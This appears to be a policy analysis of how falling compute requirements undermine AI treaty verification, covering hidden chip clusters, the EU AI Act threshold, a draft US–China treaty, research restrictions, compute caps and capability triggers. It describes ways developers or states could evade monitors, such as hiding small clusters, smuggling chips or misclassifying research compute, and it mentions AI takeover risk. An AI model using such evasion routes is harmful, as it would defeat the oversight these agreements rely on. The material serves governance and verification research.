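A million chips as fast as the H100 could perform 3.4×10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, about seven times as much as the example run. A single hidden cluster of that size is very unlikely, because it would draw about 1,400 MW and the chips probably belong to many owners with lawful uses for them. But a small fraction of them would be enough to cause concern. A cluster of 10,000, or 1% of the chips, could perform 3.4×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and even a cluster of 1,000 would be enough to break the draft treaty's limit on training.

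Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace because, as Barnett notes, they may leave no formal records. The hardware in the smuggling case he cites, worth roughly 80,000 H100s, could complete the example run in about six months. But the smuggling is only alleged, the hardware may have gone to many buyers, and newer chips would cost more each. Neither this single case nor the figure of a million shows how many smuggled chips exist in total. The million also includes lawful chips whose owners are unknown. Barnett also warns that governments might stockpile chips before an agreement begins or refuse to let anyone count those in military data centres.

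To rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips by counting alone, monitors would have to account for all but 0.05% of the world's AI chips, and for a cluster of 1,000, all but 0.005%. Each time better algorithms cut the compute a project needs tenfold, the number of chips that treaty monitors can leave unaccounted for also falls tenfold.

### Which signals remain at each size

The smallest detectable project therefore depends on what monitors can use. It is about 10,000 chips if they have public satellite images and nobody is hiding the site. If a state is hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They don't estimate the probability of finding such clusters or how long a search would take, and a 100-day run leaves little time to search. If inspectors had tracked every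 chip since it left the factory, they could in principle notice that 100 were missing.

In the table, an asterisk marks an inference from the evidence above, and "unknown" means that none of the studies discussed here gives an estimate.

| | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 100–150 MW | 10–15 MW | 1–1.5 MW | 0.1–0.15 MW |
| Training compute in 100 days* | 3.4×10^26 FLOP | 3.4×10^25 FLOP | 3.4×10^24 FLOP | 3.4×10^23 FLOP |
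| Share of the world's AI chips* | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| Satellite images | Strong | Fairly strong | Weak | None |
| Electricity records | Strong* | Load visible, purpose unclear | Weak | None |
| Equipment suppliers | Strong* | Moderate* | Weak* | None* |
| Tracking of new chips | Strong | Strong | Strong | Works, but small thefts are easier |
| Records of chips sold before tracking | Moderate* | Weak* | Very weak* | Very weak* |
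| Inspection, once monitors suspect the site | Strong* | Strong* | Strong* | Strong* |
| People who might report it | Hundreds or more* | Probably hundreds* | Unknown | Unknown |
| Espionage | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Detection if a state hides the site | Likely, not certain | Uncertain | Unlikely without chip records or informants* | Very unlikely without chip records or informants* |

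## What monitoring agreements would have to change

Without chip records or informants, monitors would probably miss a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips. An agreement therefore can't keep up with falling compute requirements just by lowering its limits, because the limits would eventually become too low to enforce. Its designers could also try to slow the fall in requirements, or tie the rules to something other than training compute. All of these options require developers to reveal more about their work.

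### Fixed thresholds for declaration and oversight

Some rules let developers train large models as long as they report them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

If compute requirements fall 3x a year, a developer that stays just under an unchanged threshold of 10^25 FLOP can, after two years, train a model that would originally have taken 9×10^25 FLOP. If they fall 6x a year, it can train one that would have taken 3.6×10^26 FLOP. These gains equal about 0.37 and 0.60 points on the benchmark scale built by Ho and colleagues. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 points apart on that scale, so the developer could improve its models by about a third of that gap in the slower case, and more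 than half in the faster one, without crossing the threshold.

The table shows how far regulators would have to lower the threshold to allow only the original level of capability, and how many H100s it would take to reach the new threshold in 100 days at 40% utilisation.

| | Now | After two years at 3x a year | After two years at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the same capability | 10^25 FLOP | 1.1×10^24 FLOP | 2.8×10^23 FLOP |
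| H100s needed to reach it | 2,900 | 325 | 81 |

For the EU, the main drawback of a lower threshold is that more developers would have to comply. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so a threshold near that level would cover dozens of models that are no longer close to the frontier. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists better algorithms as a reason, but leaves open whether to raise or lower it. A regulator concerned with the most advanced models would raise it as the frontier advances, while one concerned with a fixed level of danger would lower it. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk, so the EU doesn't depend entirely on FLOP.

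A lower threshold also exposes more of each state's secrets to its rivals. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of compute before starting it. Each country would get warning of the other's progress, which might spare it an expensive emergency response to a surprise, and neither would have to stop developing AI.

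Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and could ask to visit a site if they didn't match. But to confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, the secretariat might need to know how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. A rival could use this information to learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips and which sites do military work. Even brief, regular compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and better AI systems could later extract more from the stored data.

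If the two countries lowered the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, they would have to declare many more runs, including smaller ones that are more likely to be experiments. They would get better warning but also reveal more to each other. War on the Rocks suggests designing the monitoring so that the inspected country can check what the monitors collect, keep and disclose, but says it is conjecture whether this would work against a state trying to learn more than it should.

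Negotiators faced a similar choice over nuclear tests in 1963. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban required inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, which seismologists couldn't decide for them. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. An AI agreement could likewise cover only runs that are easy to verify, but as compute requirements fell, more of the dangerous runs would be exempt.

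Falling compute requirements might also make such an agreement more attractive. According to War on the Rocks, a leading state is likely to refuse if it thinks even a short lead could bring lasting dominance. If rivals can catch up quickly with less compute, the leader has less reason to expect lasting dominance, unless it thinks it could use its lead decisively within a few months.

### A ban that has to keep tightening

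The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes much further than declaration. It would cap new training runs at 10^24 FLOP and ban further training of existing models beyond 10^23 FLOP. Without the second limit, developers could keep improving models already above the 10^24 limit, many of which anyone can download.

To get approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer has to let officials examine its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present at the site and agree in writing. They also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.

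The draft includes a procedure for lowering the limits. A technical body learns how much capability a given amount of compute now produces by testing models trained with approval. If delay would be dangerous, its director-general can immediately change the training limits or the limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves it.

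This is fast for a treaty, but either country could veto a lower limit. The tests would also miss some of the progress they are meant to measure. Approved runs use only approved methods, so the technical body would learn little about a hidden project that had found better ones. The body would therefore have to set the limits below the level its tests suggest, without knowing how far below.

If the cluster limit fell as fast as compute requirements, it would drop from 16 H100s to one in about 2.5 years if requirements fell 3x a year, or about 1.5 years if they fell 6x. Scher and colleagues mention lowering the limit to eight H100s as a possible next step. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and think it would be wrong to try.

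Inspecting many small sites would also be difficult under the treaty. A country has to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but the draft allows only 20 of these challenge inspections per country each year. That may be enough for sites of 10 MW or more, but it is very few if monitors are looking for clusters of 100 chips, since at least 10,000 data centres worldwide draw as much power as such a cluster.

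Each challenge inspection also requires consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of a site on its own territory. These are the states most able to hide a large project, and an inspection is the obvious way to confirm one. If an inspection were blocked, the two countries' intelligence agencies could keep investigating, and the draft permits sabotage or military action as a last resort.

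### Restricting research on efficiency

Scher and colleagues also want to slow the fall in compute requirements, because lower limits quickly become impractical. If restrictions on research slowed the fall from 3x to 1.5x a year, the cluster limit would take nearly seven years to go from 16 H100s to one.

The draft would restrict research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on distributed training that could evade monitoring, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Officials would divide this research into a controlled category, which they would monitor, and a prohibited one. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general capabilities.

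Scher and colleagues worry about sudden discoveries as well as steady progress. If compute requirements fell by 3x a year, the coalition would have time to adjust its limits, but another invention like the transformer might give it little warning. They think much more efficient methods probably exist, because people learn from far less data than current models do. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that limits on chips would be useless.

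Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, so the draft relies on monitoring the people who have them. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work on related ones, and track where they are employed. Auditors would work inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

The number of people to watch depends on how much expertise a violator needs:

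| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| Attendees of the main AI conferences | 70,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The first two groups are small enough for governments to follow many of their members. The estimate of 5,000 is rough. Scher and colleagues found 2,708 named contributors to models from six developers, then allowed for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that don't name theirs.

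Tracking known experts wouldn't reveal every project. Scher and colleagues concede that a small effort to develop a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may be no more willing to open classified research programmes to inspectors than military data centres. A quarter of the innovations he catalogued took almost no training compute, so monitoring chips wouldn't detect that work.

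The restrictions could still slow progress without catching every violator. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with funding and publication, since most researchers want legal, paid work. Restricting both would leave hidden projects with fewer methods to copy. A government can verify fairly easily that journals, universities and well-known companies have stopped publishing restricted work, but it is much harder to verify that a rival state has no secret research team. The restrictions are therefore more credible as a way to slow the spread of new methods than as proof that nobody is finding them.

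### Objections to research restrictions

The draft would prohibit doing, teaching, funding or publishing the most dangerous research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". Research has been restricted before. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to forgo certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, but the agreement was voluntary and the list of experiments was narrow. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. American courts never settled whether this rule violates freedom of speech. In 1979, the government sued a magazine to stop it from publishing the supposed secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

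It would also be hard to decide which AI research to restrict. A more efficient training method might help one team design drugs and another train a dangerous general-purpose model. Banning the method would deprive medical researchers of a useful tool, but permitting it under an exemption for applications such as drug design would create a loophole.

Interviews and employment checks would intrude on thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. The draft allows a researcher's own government to supervise interviews by foreign officials. Supervision might prevent abuse, but it would also discourage the researcher from reporting a secret government project. The whistleblower channels, which can be anonymous and come with offers of asylum, are better suited to such reports.

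Critics fear that governments would use these powers to control their citizens. Scher and colleagues reply that it would be worse if a private company built superintelligence and left between one and ten people in control of it, which might happen without these powers. This reply is strong for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would see it as a request to accept permanent surveillance to guard against an unlikely event.

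The treaty could also spread the methods it is supposed to contain. Inspectors are not allowed to take data from a training site, but they can read the code, and the technical body must share everything it receives with the American and Chinese governments. A company that wanted to use an efficient private method in a monitored run would presumably have to disclose it to get it onto the approved list. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information as a drawback of the agreement. They suggest more automated checks and less physical access at the most sensitive sites, which protects secrets but makes violations there easier to hide.

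### Capping the compute spent on capabilities research

A cap on research compute would slow the search for better methods without requiring officials to judge individual ideas. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies report how they use their chips and then shift most of those chips away from work that makes AI more capable.

The company would log every job on its chips, convert the time used into a common unit and classify the job. Capabilities research would include training better models, generating data for them, testing new algorithms and running AI systems that help with any of these. Work that improved both safety and capability would count as capabilities research. An outside auditor would verify the totals.

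In an example disclosure, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. Larsen and Dean suggest capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027. The company would have to cut the compute it uses for this research by a factor of more than four, and could use the freed chips for customers or safety research.

A limit on individual training runs slows algorithmic progress much less than a cap on total compute would. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP per run, a company could still run thousands of smaller experiments to find more efficient methods. A cap on total compute would count all of those experiments together. It would also restrict AI systems that do research, because their computing time counts toward the total.

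Larsen and Dean expect an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid progress, once AI systems automate AI research. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay it by a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's proposed treaty. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and say they aren't very confident in any detail.

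Efficiency gains weaken this cap too, since 15% of the same chips supports more research each year. Buying new chips also weakens it, because the cap limits a share of total compute. If the example company doubled its total compute every year, 15% of it would exceed its original capabilities compute after about 2.1 years. Regulators could lower the percentage or cap the absolute amount, but the company would then give up even more progress.

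Companies would also have an incentive to misclassify work. In the original version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that their basic auditing method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They warn that, even without anyone deliberately lying, a company might use outside compute that doesn't appear in its records or label capabilities research as something else. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using the permitted 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

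To make this harder, each report would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capabilities research. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks, eventually with legal penalties for false statements. The audits would also help enforce other rules, because without them a company could follow a safety requirement on most of its chips and ignore it on the rest.

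The cap applies only to companies that submit to audits, so it doesn't directly limit a hidden project. It may help indirectly by giving that project fewer new methods to copy. But the cap would also leave companies with more chips for serving customers, which could make distillation cheaper for a hidden project.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It concludes that limiting American companies' compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it, because Chinese developers would have less to learn from. The estimate covers public companies, but a hidden project that relies on copying should slow down for the same reason. It would still get closer to the frontier, because the frontier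 would be moving more slowly.

### Triggers based on capability or automation

An agreement could instead take effect when AI systems gain a particular ability, or when they do a particular share of AI research. Like the recursion trigger in MAIM, such a rule doesn't become outdated when training requires less compute.

Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer this approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They would first define when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed that point, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This resembles Larsen and Dean's proposal, except that the restrictions would begin only after there was evidence of danger.

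Testing a model's capabilities requires access to the model. Parties that distrust each other also have to confirm that the developer has submitted the right model and that neither side can steal the other's secrets during the test. Scher and Thiergart describe secure processors that run only code both sides have approved. These could show that the tested model is the one in use, but current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The parties would also need tests that reliably detect the dangerous ability, and Scher and Thiergart consider the science of such tests immature.

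A rule triggered by a finished model's capabilities takes effect only after the developer has trained the model. This is a serious weakness if the model could do great harm while running on a few chips, because it is hard to verify that the developer has deleted it. Testing smaller or partly trained versions would give earlier warning, but nobody can yet reliably predict from them what the finished model will do. A capability trigger therefore needs a wide safety margin, or a compute limit as a backup.

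Research automation is even harder to observe from outside. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticises Dario Amodei's proposal for a "speed limit" on AI self-improvement, which he modelled on the Cold War agreements that capped missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI is training a successor or answering users' questions.

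Amodei also proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. They could examine experiment records, see how often people correct the AI systems and ask staff what they do. This access is much more informative than a count of chips, but it exposes a company's most valuable methods, and rival states would be far less willing than companies to allow it.

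Even inside access may not show clearly how much AI is speeding up progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in progress. METR used unpublished Anthropic data and the company's own measure of capability, so outsiders can't easily check the result. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. If an agreement required restrictions once progress reached a certain rate, a company could dispute the measurement just as the restrictions were due to take effect.

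Governments receive little of the information they would need. Fist and colleagues describe two bills before the US Congress that would help. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to submit confidential reports on the catastrophic risks of models they use internally and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models with a demonstrated ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research.

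They would leave much of the rest to voluntary disclosure, though, including information about what AI can automate. This limits the burden on companies, but it fits poorly with a policy that depends on noticing when automation becomes dangerous. A company getting close to the trigger would have good reason to publish less.

### Steps that would keep options open

Governments can prepare for these designs without choosing one now. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to help develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, aren't convinced that a slowdown will be necessary, but they think the possibility justifies inexpensive preparation.

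Barnett first recommends finding out where AI chips are. He wants new chips to work only if they securely confirm their location, and he wants governments to encourage small customers to rent chips in large data centres instead of buying their own. Records of chip locations become more valuable as compute requirements fall, because they remain useful for clusters too small for satellites to find.

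Barnett also wants to keep chip production concentrated. New factories can take years to build, but once a country has one, it can make untracked chips for years. He would therefore allow exports of manufacturing equipment only to countries likely to accept future monitoring.

Verification tools take the longest to prepare. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing monitoring features able to withstand covert attacks by states would take two to five years. Over that time, compute requirements would fall by a factor of 9 to 243 if they fell 3x a year, or 36 to about 7,800 if they fell 6x a year. A government that started this work only when it wanted an agreement could end up needing limits far below the ones it had planned to enforce.

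Some tools might be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. It would check what a chip was doing, and its case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They also suggest limiting how much data can leave a group of chips (128, for example). The group could still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

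Better algorithms would also weaken the data limit. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP on their own in about 230 days. If the coalition lowered its training limit tenfold, to 10^23 FLOP, they could reach the new limit in 23 days. The groups would then have to be smaller, or inspectors would have to examine what the chips were being used for.

### The case against paying now

Preparing for a danger that never arrives wastes money. Noahpinion summarises several sceptics' arguments against an imminent intelligence explosion. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process and that faster progress requires exponentially more money and compute. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. If they are right, governments have more time and could wait until they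 know which abilities are dangerous and which monitoring tools work.

This is a better argument against early restrictions than against all preparation. Compute requirements can keep falling without an intelligence explosion, and the two-year calculations above assume no acceleration. But if the models that become cheap to train are harmless, cheaper training is a benefit, and a government that spent years preparing to restrict them would have gained little.

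Some preparations would also do harm. Fist and colleagues want early measures to have few downsides if the risks prove small, and to avoid regulations that could concentrate power in a few companies. Research on verification tools meets these conditions fairly well. Steering small buyers towards rented chips is more doubtful, because it would make them dependent on the largest cloud providers. A chip that stops working when it can't confirm its location might shut down because of a technical fault, or give an attacker a way to disable it.

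Export controls could make an agreement harder to reach. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of an AI race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the other side races to overtake it. The model predicts that this ends when the other side becomes more worried about catastrophe, rather than when it has fewer chips. Fist and colleagues instead expect a larger American lead to provide time and bargaining power. Export controls may provide both for a while, but they also encourage China to build its own supply chain, which would be harder for an international coalition to monitor.

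Delay matters more for some of these measures than for others. Postponing research on verification tools by two years would probably delay the tools by about two years, but if governments postpone chip records, they may never find some of the chips sold in the meantime. A register of large chip sales would not slow AI development, and it could help enforce existing export controls even if no treaty followed. Restrictions on research, by contrast, would have drawbacks from the start, and sceptics have good reason to demand stronger evidence before accepting them.
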